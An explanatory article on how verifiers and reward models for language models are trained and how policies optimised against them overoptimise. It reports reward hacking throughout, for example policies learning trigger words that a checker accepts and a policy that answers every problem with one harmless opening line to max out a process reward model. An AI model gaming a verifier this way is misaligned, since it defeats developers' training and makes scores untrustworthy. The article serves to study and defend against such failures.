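# Training verifiers on fixed pools of flawed solutions or against adaptive adversaries

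## What a verifier learns from flawed solutions, and what makes an adversary adaptive

In machine learning, a verifier is a program or model that takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns a score for how likely the solution is to be correct. Developers of large language models use verifiers to separate good answers from bad ones when a model can generate many candidates, especially in mathematics and programming. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides them into symbolic verifiers, such as answer checkers, compilers and proof checkers; learned verifiers, which are neural networks; and hybrids, which might run a program's tests and then use a learned judge to assess its style.

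A verifier learns to judge correctness from solutions labeled right or wrong. The wrong ones are harder to cover because a problem usually has far more wrong solutions than right ones. A research team can collect flawed solutions once and train on that fixed pool, or it can use an adaptive adversary that keeps producing new ones in response to the verifier's current mistakes. Researchers disagree about how much adaptation is worth the resources it requires.

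Reward models and critics are both learned verifiers. A reward model scores the overall quality of an answer, while a critic points out particular faults. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution. A process reward model scores each reasoning step and may also score the final answer.

The simplest use of a verifier is best-of-n selection: sample n solutions to a problem, score them all, return the one with the highest score. The model that wrote the solutions stays as it was. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the score becomes the reward for training another model, known as the policy. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one problem, gives answer i the advantage

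A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is its reward, and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely in future. The true correctness of an answer appears nowhere in this formula. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, point out that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. That includes false positives, meaning flawed solutions that the verifier passes as correct.

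### The 2021 recipe

The usual way of training such a verifier goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The OpenAI team built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and used 7,500 of them for training. They fine-tuned a language model on those problems for two passes, stopping there because its solutions grew less varied after that, and then froze it. They sampled 100 solutions per problem from this generator, about 750,000 in all, and marked each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. Then they trained a second model on that pool, for a single pass, to predict the probability that a solution is correct.

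At test time they sampled 100 solutions to each new problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, about the same gain as from a thirtyfold increase in model size.

The recipe takes little human labor because nobody has to read the solutions. An answer key with 7,500 entries yields 750,000 labels, and the generator supplies the mistakes. Some labels are wrong, since a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning is marked correct. Labs still use forms of the recipe for much the same reason. *AgentV-RL* (2026) trains a verifier with a reward of +1 when its verdict matches the known label and −1 when it does not, then tests it by best-of-n selection. With a verifier built on a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems rose from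 73.8% with 32 candidates to 79.0% with 128.

In the 2021 paper, accuracy with the 6-billion-parameter verifier improved as the number of candidates grew to 400 and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed this to a growing risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and suspected that the verifier might be relying on coarse heuristics suited to one generator's solutions. They did not test this, but it is a reasonable worry about any pool from a single model.

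### Why accuracy on the pool can mislead

Call the verifier's verdict V and the verdict of the trusted standard V*, each 0 or 1. The pool's solutions follow some distribution D, and accuracy on the pool is the probability under D that V and V* agree. Training changes the policy π so as to raise the average of V over the policy's own solutions, the proxy score. What the developers want is the average of V*, the true score. The gap between them is

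proxy score − true score = P_π(V = 1, V* = 0) − P_π(V = 0, V* = 1),

the share of false positives minus the share of correct solutions that the verifier rejects. Both probabilities are under π, and D has dropped out.

Suppose one in 10,000 solutions in the pool has a particular kind of flaw, and the verifier accepts it every time. This lowers the verifier's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which no developer would notice. But a policy that learns to produce this flaw on every problem has a perfect proxy score and a true score of zero. A false positive that a policy can learn to produce reliably is an exploit. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy score keeps rising while the true score falls.

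Random errors are much less dangerous because no feature of a policy's answers causes them, so the policy can't learn to exploit them. If the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejects right ones with probability ρ⁻, whatever the answer looks like, the expected reward is ρ⁺ for a wrong answer and 1 − ρ⁻ for a right one. Subtracting the group mean removes the ρ⁺ common to both, which leaves the expected learning signal multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. The signal keeps its direction as long as J is positive. With both error rates at 20%, J is 0.6, so the policy still improves, but more slowly.

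Systematic errors do have such a feature. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added systematic errors to an otherwise exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then trained two small language models against it. In one run, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The policy learned to open with that word and mostly still did the sum properly, but it stopped improving once every answer earned full reward. In another run, the checker accepted any answer containing "python". The policy began writing Python-like code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

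The two words differed in how the behaviour attached to each related to doing the task. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, computed from the true reward, of the answers that contain the trigger. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage mostly faded during training.

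The checker's overall error rate poorly predicted the quality of the trained policy. When the checker accepted wrong answers within a tolerance on both sides of the true sum, training stalled at a mediocre level. When it accepted them on only one side, it made strictly fewer errors, but the resulting policy was worse. These were hand-made errors in one arithmetic task, and a real verifier's mistakes are messier, but the experiment is enough to show that high average accuracy doesn't guarantee a verifier is safe to train against.

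Selection error may be a better measure. It is the probability, over pairs of solutions that differ in true quality, that the verifier scores the worse one higher. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) use it in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. Some imperfect verifiers in their experiments did no harm, and they attribute the harm done by others to "optimism about a behaviour the policy can reach".

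### Levels of adaptation

An adversary is adaptive when the flawed solutions it supplies change in response to the verifier they are meant to fool. The degree of adaptation varies widely, and four levels cover most published experiments.

- Level 0: developers make the pool without consulting the verifier. The 2021 recipe belongs here. So does the method in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), which uses symbolic checks to synthesise reasoning chains with controlled errors.
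- Level 1: developers search for flaws that fool an earlier verifier, then freeze what they find. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected human labels this way.
- Level 2: developers refresh the pool with solutions from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system for mathematical proofs whose developers alternate between improving the verifier and improving the proof generator, and spend extra computation on labelling new, harder proofs automatically.
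- Level 3: developers train an adversary against the current verifier in every round, a round being one cycle of training the verifier and then training the policy or adversary against it. In the prover-verifier games of Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, a "sneaky" prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing, while a "helpful" prover earns it for convincing correct ones.

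Level 1 produces a fixed file, but one that was partly shaped by an adversarial process. Lightman and colleagues wanted people to mark every step of a solution as good or bad. Because this is expensive, they didn't want to spend money on labelling obvious mistakes. They showed their labellers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which their current best process reward model rated highly but which ended in the wrong answer. The verifier had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these solutions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

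In a smaller simulation, with a large verifier replacing the human labellers, they estimated that this selection method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform selection. They also tried retraining the selecting model as labels came in, but this was unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and it did not improve the verifiers. None of this involved training a policy against the verifier, so the 2.6 estimate applies to how fast a verifier improves at best-of-n selection, not to how well it resists exploitation.

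Besides its level, an adversary's strength depends on what it can see of the verifier. An adversary that sees a numerical score has more to work with than one that sees only accept or reject, and one with access to the verifier's weights has more still. Kirchner and colleagues let their provers learn from the score, and say that a fuller test would add attacks that use the weights. Budget matters just as much. In best-of-n selection, the budget is n. In reinforcement learning, it is the number of training steps or the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. A claim that a verifier "resists attack" means little without the length of the attack. Kirchner and colleagues gave their test attackers up to 8,000 steps.

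Experiments also differ in the number of rounds and the variety of flaws, and variety can matter a good deal even without adaptation. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a coding agent to write tests that reject wrong software repairs, and compared several sources of wrong repairs. When the flaws came only from fixed rules, such as shifting a boundary or altering a value, the tests ended up catching every flaw on 100% of the training problems but only 66% of fresh flaws on held-out problems. With flaws from a weak language model, the two figures were 99% and 71%, and with a strong model they were 88% and 85%. The strong model was frozen throughout, so the gain from 66% to 85% did not come from an adversary that learns. Comparisons between a fixed pool and an adaptive adversary can easily confuse the effect of adaptation with the effect of harder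 and more varied flaws, which an adaptive adversary usually also supplies.

### The case for a broad pool and the case against

On one view, a broad enough fixed pool teaches a verifier the real difference between right and wrong. A verifier that checks whether each step follows from the last doesn't need to have seen a particular mistake before, just as someone who understands long division can spot a new error. Supporters can also argue that policies learn well even when many rewards are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards of 40% of the questions flipped, against 75.9% with clean rewards, though flipped rewards are random errors, which are the mild kind. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives the optimistic conclusion in its title, but the study leaves open which errors produce which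 training outcomes.

The best theoretical support comes from *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025). Its construction assumes a finite set Σ of possible reasoning steps and a trusted reasoner that can list every correct proof of each training problem, with at most k proofs per problem. The proofs of each problem form a tree, and at each point in the tree, the pool includes one flawed example for every step in Σ that does not continue a correct proof. Any flawed solution to that problem, whatever its source, must leave the tree at some first step, and the pool already includes an example ending in that step. A verifier that makes no mistakes on the pool therefore cannot accept a flawed solution to any of the training problems.

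A standard argument extends this to new problems. If one of |H| candidate verifiers is perfect, then (1/ε)(log |H| + log 1/δ) training problems are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the chosen verifier accepts all the listed proofs and no flawed ones on all but a fraction ε of new problems from the same source. A verifier is sound against a class of provers if it rejects every incorrect solution they produce, and here the class includes all provers. So training on a fixed pool can, in principle, produce a verifier that no adaptive adversary can fool on all but that fraction of problems.

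One drawback is that the pool can need up to k × T × |Σ| examples for each training problem, where T is the length of a proof and |Σ| is the number of possible steps. If a step is five tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, |Σ| is about 3 × 10²³. The verifier also rejects any valid proof that the trusted reasoner did not list.

The opposing view is that a verifier trained on any pool a developer can realistically build will still make errors, and that optimising against it will expose them. Balcan and colleagues also provide an argument for this view. They define a "simple" verifier, which learns from randomly drawn solutions with the first faulty step marked. It needs a similarly modest number of examples, but its guarantee covers only solutions from the distribution it trained on. If a model uses the verifier to revise its work, it can replace step 5 whenever the verifier flags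 that step, and keep revising until a solution passes. That solution was shaped by the verifier's feedback and no longer comes from the training distribution, so the guarantee does not apply. Real pools are much more like random samples than exhaustive trees, so this is the more realistic of the two theorems.

Some measurements support this. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier working without reference answers had its rejection rate for wrong solutions fall from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. This was outside reinforcement learning, and nobody had optimised against the verifier; the flaws had changed. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared rule-based and language-model verifiers in mathematics and, according to Egashira and colleagues, found the language models more accurate on a fixed dataset but easier for a policy to exploit.

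In the coding experiment, Mohsin and colleagues tested their trained verifier on four sources of wrong repairs, each further from its training than the last. It rejected 91% of flaws from familiar rules, 84% from new rules, 79% from a language model kept out of training, and 74% of the natural mistakes of independent systems. They attribute the decline to the increasing distance from the training flaws. But the same model before this training fell more steeply across the four sources, from 72% to 51%, so the natural mistakes may just be harder to catch. The improvement over the untrained model grew from 19 points to 23. This supports the case for broad pools, although the training flaws were variants of the policy's own current repairs and so didn't strictly form a fixed pool. A sceptic could point out that the verifier still accepted 26% of the natural mistakes, even though the systems that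 made them were only trying to fix the software and had never been rewarded for fooling it.

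## Fixed reward models under growing optimisation pressure

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of how true quality changes as a policy is optimised harder against a fixed verifier. Their verifiers were reward models for general instruction-following, so a good answer was one that people would prefer rather than one with a checkable solution. Developers had often seen overoptimisation before, but measuring it was expensive because people had to judge the policy's answers again at every stage of training.

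### A gold model in place of people

The OpenAI team avoided this cost by replacing the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from an earlier project, InstructGPT. They treated this "gold" model's score as the true score. The starting policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. The resulting 100,000 comparisons formed a level 0 pool, which the team never updated. They kept 10% for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. The method became standard, and Adv-RM, a later adversarial training method, reuses it.

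The team applied optimisation pressure through best-of-n selection and through reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization. One example is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Scores on individual questions fluctuate like this, but averages over many questions form smooth curves.

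### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 candidates costs about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) and gives a d of about 2.4. With scores shifted so that the starting policy averages zero, the gold score R followed

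R_bon(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon d) for best-of-n, and

R_RL(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL log d) for reinforcement learning.

In both formulas, the bracketed term is the average gain in true score per unit of distance. For best-of-n, α_bon is this average at the start, and β_bon is how much it falls per unit of d. For reinforcement learning, α_RL is the average at d = 1, and β_RL sets how much it falls each time d grows by a constant factor.

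The peaks and zeros follow from the formulas by algebra. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β, and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a height of β times that distance, and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Once a curve falls below zero, the optimised policy has a lower gold-model score than the initial policy, however high its proxy score.

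The formulas are fitted to data without a derivation, and the second can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But the team chose the first formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same point. Lambert puts the difference at roughly tenfold in *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, while each reinforcement-learning step builds on the one before, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for another. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike.

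### Reward-model size, data and penalties

With the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data fixed, larger reward models gave a higher and later peak and a gentler decline. In reinforcement learning, one value of α_RL fitted every reward model, while β_RL shrank as the reward model grew. Because β_RL sits inside an exponent, small changes in it can move the peak a lot. For example, with invented numbers, if α_RL is 1 and β_RL falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and rises from 1.4 to 1.8.

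More data also raised the true score and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients changed less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than random guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.684, against 0.686 after one pass, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Improving the reward models therefore required new examples, and the team's only source of these was the starting policy.

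Two other results were less expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better position than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' true scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to the reward, the usual defence against overoptimisation, only had the effect of stopping early, without raising the curve of true score against KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested just two policy sizes and warn that the penalty result may depend on their training settings.

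### Why the true score falls

Random noise alone does not explain the decline in true score, because it slows a policy's progress without reversing it. If the proxy score is the sum of the true score and noise, and these two are independent and normally distributed, the expected true score still rises by Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) for each point of proxy score.

Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the reward model trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will eventually write answers so long that this is no longer true. They link α to the noise and β to these failures. A reader of the forum post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* doubted that the two effects separate so neatly, and a co-author replied that the division is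 "a bit blurry" beyond the simplest kind of noise.

### The same shape without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms, of which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known, train the policy on a dataset of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether removing the reward model also prevents exploitation. It tests DPO and two related algorithms on summarising Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones, and its judgements replaced the gold score.

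Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. With weak penalties, the best policy often appeared after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost at once, while the largest declined less, and hardly at all under one of the three methods.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt that has three possible answers. The data consist of two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. A policy that divides its probability equally between those two answers minimises the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged. Real comparison data leave almost every possible answer unjudged, so training can easily shift probability towards bad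 answers. This suggests that the finite, fixed pool is the common cause of these failures, and that using a reward model is only one way they can arise.

### Recent verifiers

Some of the much stronger verifiers that have appeared since 2022 still show the old divergence. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. Three frontier models served as the trusted standard. At each checkpoint, the team counted the criteria that the verifier had newly credited but all three trusted models rejected.

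With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On the starting policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate was 10.3%, about twice GPT-OSS-120B's 4.8%. Over training on both subjects, however, the weaker verifier gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the stronger one. The fixed test therefore ranked the verifiers correctly but badly understated the difference between them. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier about as much as the 7-billion-parameter policy did, in line with the 2022 finding on policy size.

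In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a case where verifiers that were more accurate on a fixed test usually produced worse policies. The verifiers were story judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, trained to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Some reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size, but policies trained against the judges that answered at once reached a higher peak score from the gold judge in seven of eight matched comparisons. Within one training run, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

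This counts against an idea that Gao and colleagues had found weak support for, that two reward models with the same test loss are equally robust. However, the gold judge also answered without reasoning, and its preferences might just be similar to those of the judges that did best. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge in 42, which is too close to half to show which policy was better. Policy size mattered here too, at least with reasoning judges. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of the run.

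### How far more data goes

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one: the best achievable gain in true score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the pool and K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend.

The argument assumes that the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. Moving a policy by K nats can then raise its average true score by at most √(2K) standard deviations, even with perfect information. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others. The best of 2M normal draws is about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean, which limits the gain from any use of the pool. The gain cannot exceed the smaller of these two limits. Setting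 K well below log M therefore wastes data, while setting it well above risks overoptimisation.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled M comparisons, between 600 and 300,000, for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results for this proxy don't determine whether √log M or log M is the right form, though √log M fit the larger proxies better. Returns diminish sharply under either form. With √log M alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

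Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers instead of training policies. They assume in their theory that whoever chooses the comparisons knows nothing about the answers' scores, so the law describes fixed pools. They leave adaptively chosen comparisons to future work.

### A worked example

The same reweighting shows how a rare exploit comes to dominate. Suppose a policy gives correct answers 45% of the time, ordinary wrong answers 54.9% of the time, and answers with one particular flaw 0.1% of the time. The verifier scores these 3, 0 and 5. If training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the total to one. Here β is the strength of the penalty, unrelated to β_bon or β_RL, and a lower β means more optimisation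 pressure.

At β = 1, the multiplier is about 20 for correct answers, 1 for ordinary wrong ones and 148 for the exploit. The resulting weights are 9.04 (0.45 × 20.1) for correct answers, 0.549 for ordinary wrong ones and 0.148 for the exploit, so accuracy is 9.04/9.74, or about 93%. At β = 0.25, the multipliers are about 163,000 for correct answers and 485 million for the exploit, and accuracy falls to about 13%.

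| β | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Exploit | Average verifier score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 45.0% | 54.9% | 0.1% | 1.36 | 0 |
| 1 | 92.8% | 5.6% | 1.5% | 2.86 | 0.59 |
| 0.74 | 94.8% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 88.9% | 0.3% | 10.8% | 3.21 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 13.1% | under 0.1% | 86.9% | 4.74 | 5.72 |

The verifier's average score rises all the way down the table, while accuracy peaks near β = 0.74. At first, more pressure mostly removes ordinary mistakes. Once few are left, it mainly replaces correct answers with the exploit.

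In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) offer a theorem that, under both this reweighting and best-of-n, true reward either keeps moving in one direction as pressure grows or reverses direction exactly once. It reverses once in the example because correct answers score above ordinary mistakes and below the exploit. But they state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which seems too broad. If a few very rare correct answers scored 6, accuracy would eventually rise again as β approached zero.

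### What retraining could change

The exploit becomes more common than correct answers when β falls below 2/ln(450), or about 0.33, because 0.001 × exp(5/β) then exceeds 0.45 × exp(3/β). To prevent this, a developer needs to have seen the exploit. It makes up 0.1 of the 55 percentage points of wrong answers from the starting policy, so a fixed pool of 1,000 flawed answers from that policy holds about two copies, with a 16% chance of holding none. By contrast, 1,000 answers from the policy trained at β = 0.25 include about 870 copies, so that policy is much better for finding the verifier's mistake, though it is poor at solving problems.

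Suppose the developer labels those answers and retrains the verifier, which now scores this flaw 0. Suppose also that the next exploit scores 5 but appears only once in a million answers. If optimisation restarts from the original policy, the new exploit becomes more common than correct answers when β falls below 2/ln(450,000), or about 0.15. Accuracy at β = 0.25 rises from 13% to 99%. A fixed pool of 1,000 flawed answers from the starting policy would have had about a 1 in 550 chance of including this second exploit.

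The improvement is large but grows slowly with rarity. The second exploit is a thousand times rarer than the first, but the KL divergence at which it overtakes correct answers is only about twice as high, 6.6 nats instead of 3.2. Narrowing a policy to an event of probability p takes log(1/p) nats, so optimisation reaches very rare answers sooner than one might expect. This fits the rule from Aouad and colleagues that K should be about log M, because a pool of M random answers will usually miss flaws much rarer than one in M, and log M nats is about enough to reach them.

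All this depends on some generous assumptions, most importantly that retraining creates no new errors. A real verifier's scores all depend on the same weights. If correcting one mistake made the verifier give a 5 to another flaw that occurs in one in a thousand answers, the threshold would return to 0.33. The example also assumes perfect labels, only three kinds of answer, and training that reaches the mathematical optimum. A real training run might never sample a one-in-a-million answer, which would make the verifier safer than the example suggests. But a real policy can reach a rare flaw through more common ones that resemble it.

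The next exploit might also score higher. If the one-in-a-million flaw had a score of 10 instead of 5, it would overtake correct answers at β = 0.54, sooner than the first exploit did. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) likewise warns that rare, extreme proxy scores can dominate this kind of reweighting. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied when a KL penalty protects against such errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If extreme errors are rare enough (a "light-tailed" distribution), loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the base model. The reward models they measured appeared light-tailed, but they think future sources of reward may not be.

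Gao and colleagues could not test any of this, because they never retrained a reward model on the optimised policy's outputs. They used the gold model's scores for those outputs only to draw the curves. The study is strong evidence that proxies trained once on the starting policy's answers eventually fail under optimisation pressure. It does not show whether the same proxies would have lasted longer with fresh comparisons, and its policies were too weak to manipulate a verifier deliberately.

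They did extrapolate. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one, adding up k copies of the reinforcement-learning curve, each of length d/k, gives

R_RL(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL log d + β_RL log k).

Retraining adds β_RL d log k to the true score but does not change the losses from simple noise. The calculation assumes that distances add across stages and that α_RL and β_RL stay the same after every retraining, so that each new reward model is as good on the shifted policy's answers as the first was on the original policy's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left testing that assumption to future work, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later tested it by retraining reward models in a similar synthetic setting.

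## Process reward models that pass fixed tests and fail in training

Process reward models should be harder to exploit than outcome reward models, because they check every step. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested this on three open process reward models for mathematics. Without retraining the verifiers, they altered existing solutions and measured how the scores changed, then trained a policy on the scores.

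Two of the verifiers, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, come from the Skywork family. After each step they estimate the probability that the solution will succeed, and the last estimate is the solution's score. The third, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first mistake, so the lowest step score is the solution's score. All scores run from 0 to 1.

### Tests on altered solutions

The fixed tests start from ProcessBench, a public collection of model-written solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. GPT-4o edited these solutions in eight ways. Four edits keep the meaning: rewording, padding, shortening, and reordering within a step. The other four break the logic by attaching the solution to a different question, changing the numbers in the question, inserting an unfounded assumption, or deleting the question. GPT-4o checked the edits, and the team inspected by hand any that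 moved a score by more than 0.5.

The two 7-billion-parameter verifiers were robust to the harmless edits. Nearly all scores changed by less than 0.1, and the average change was between −0.01 and −0.04.

The logic-breaking edits gave a more mixed picture, which Tiwari and colleagues describe as opposite blind spots. In their account, Skywork reliably marks down a solution attached to the wrong question, with changes clustering around −0.8, but reacts weakly to unfounded assumptions. Qwen largely misses the wrong question but catches many of the assumptions, often dropping its score by a full point. Their average score changes don't fit this account very well:

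| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changed numbers | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question deleted | −0.07 | −0.20 |

On average, Qwen penalised the wrong question more than Skywork did. Skywork's changes on that edit have a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of them can be −0.8 or lower. "Reliably" is therefore too strong. Both verifiers miss some broken logic, and Qwen is stricter on three of the four edits. A developer choosing between them on these results would probably pick Qwen.

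Removing the question hardly changes Qwen's score. The score seems to depend on whether each step is sound in itself, and little on whether the steps answer the question.

### Training on the scores

The policy in the training test was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model. It was trained with GRPO on the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students. The verifier's score was the only reward. One run used the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model as the verifier, and another used Qwen.

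Against Skywork, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. Against Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. Tiwari and colleagues summarise the two runs as scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

The two verifiers rewarded very different habits. With Qwen, the policy ended up giving the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mistake, so Qwen has nothing to mark down. Adding more steps can't help either, because

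min(r₁, …, rₙ, rₙ₊₁) ≤ min(r₁, …, rₙ),

where rᵢ is the score of step i. Once the opening line scores 1.0, a complete and correct solution can at best tie with it. Skywork's scores are meant to reflect progress towards an answer, and there the policy learned to write elaborate, mathematical-looking reasoning that was wrong.

To find out how much of Skywork's reward came from style, the team had the trained policy attempt the 2025 AIME problems, which it had not trained on, and then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rewording. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 that training had added, or 43%.

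This figure measures dependence on particular wording, and the other 57% is not evidence of better mathematics. A reworded solution keeps its structure and still looks thorough, which may also attract reward, and accuracy on the practice problems had barely moved. The figure may also be slightly too high, since rewording might lower the score of any solution, but in the fixed tests it lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average.

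The drop of 0.169 is therefore about eight times as large as the fixed tests would suggest, though the comparison is loose because the verifiers differed in size. The likely reason is that training the policy against Skywork selected for wording that Skywork scores highly, while the ProcessBench solutions come from models that never trained against it.

### Why the fixed tests missed it

Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search worked very well on the smaller Skywork model and failed on Qwen. Qwen was the only verifier to go through all the tests, and at this point it looked like the most robust of the three, but an ordinary training run that wasn't meant to attack it drove the score it gave to the maximum.

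The minimum rule can explain both results. A bad step's low score caps the total for as long as the step remains in the solution. A policy can avoid this cap by leaving out the bad step along with everything else after the introduction. All eight edits kept the body of the solution, so the fixed tests never measured the score of an introduction alone.

Error rates also predict the outcome of training poorly because some mistakes spread from one problem to others. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this effect with a tiny policy and 64 multiplication problems. Their verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem, so its false positive rate never changed. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, GRPO training cut the share of rewarded answers that were wrong by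 about 10 percentage points, from about 13%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the share rose by 66 points.

The policy uses the same weights for every problem, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes the same kind of answer more likely on others, while rejecting it makes it less likely. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a verifier that removed equal numbers of errors. The repair that removed an error shared across problems led to higher final policy accuracy, by 8 points at one learning rate and by 38 at a higher one. Qwen's weakness is also shared across problems, since the same opening line fits any of them.

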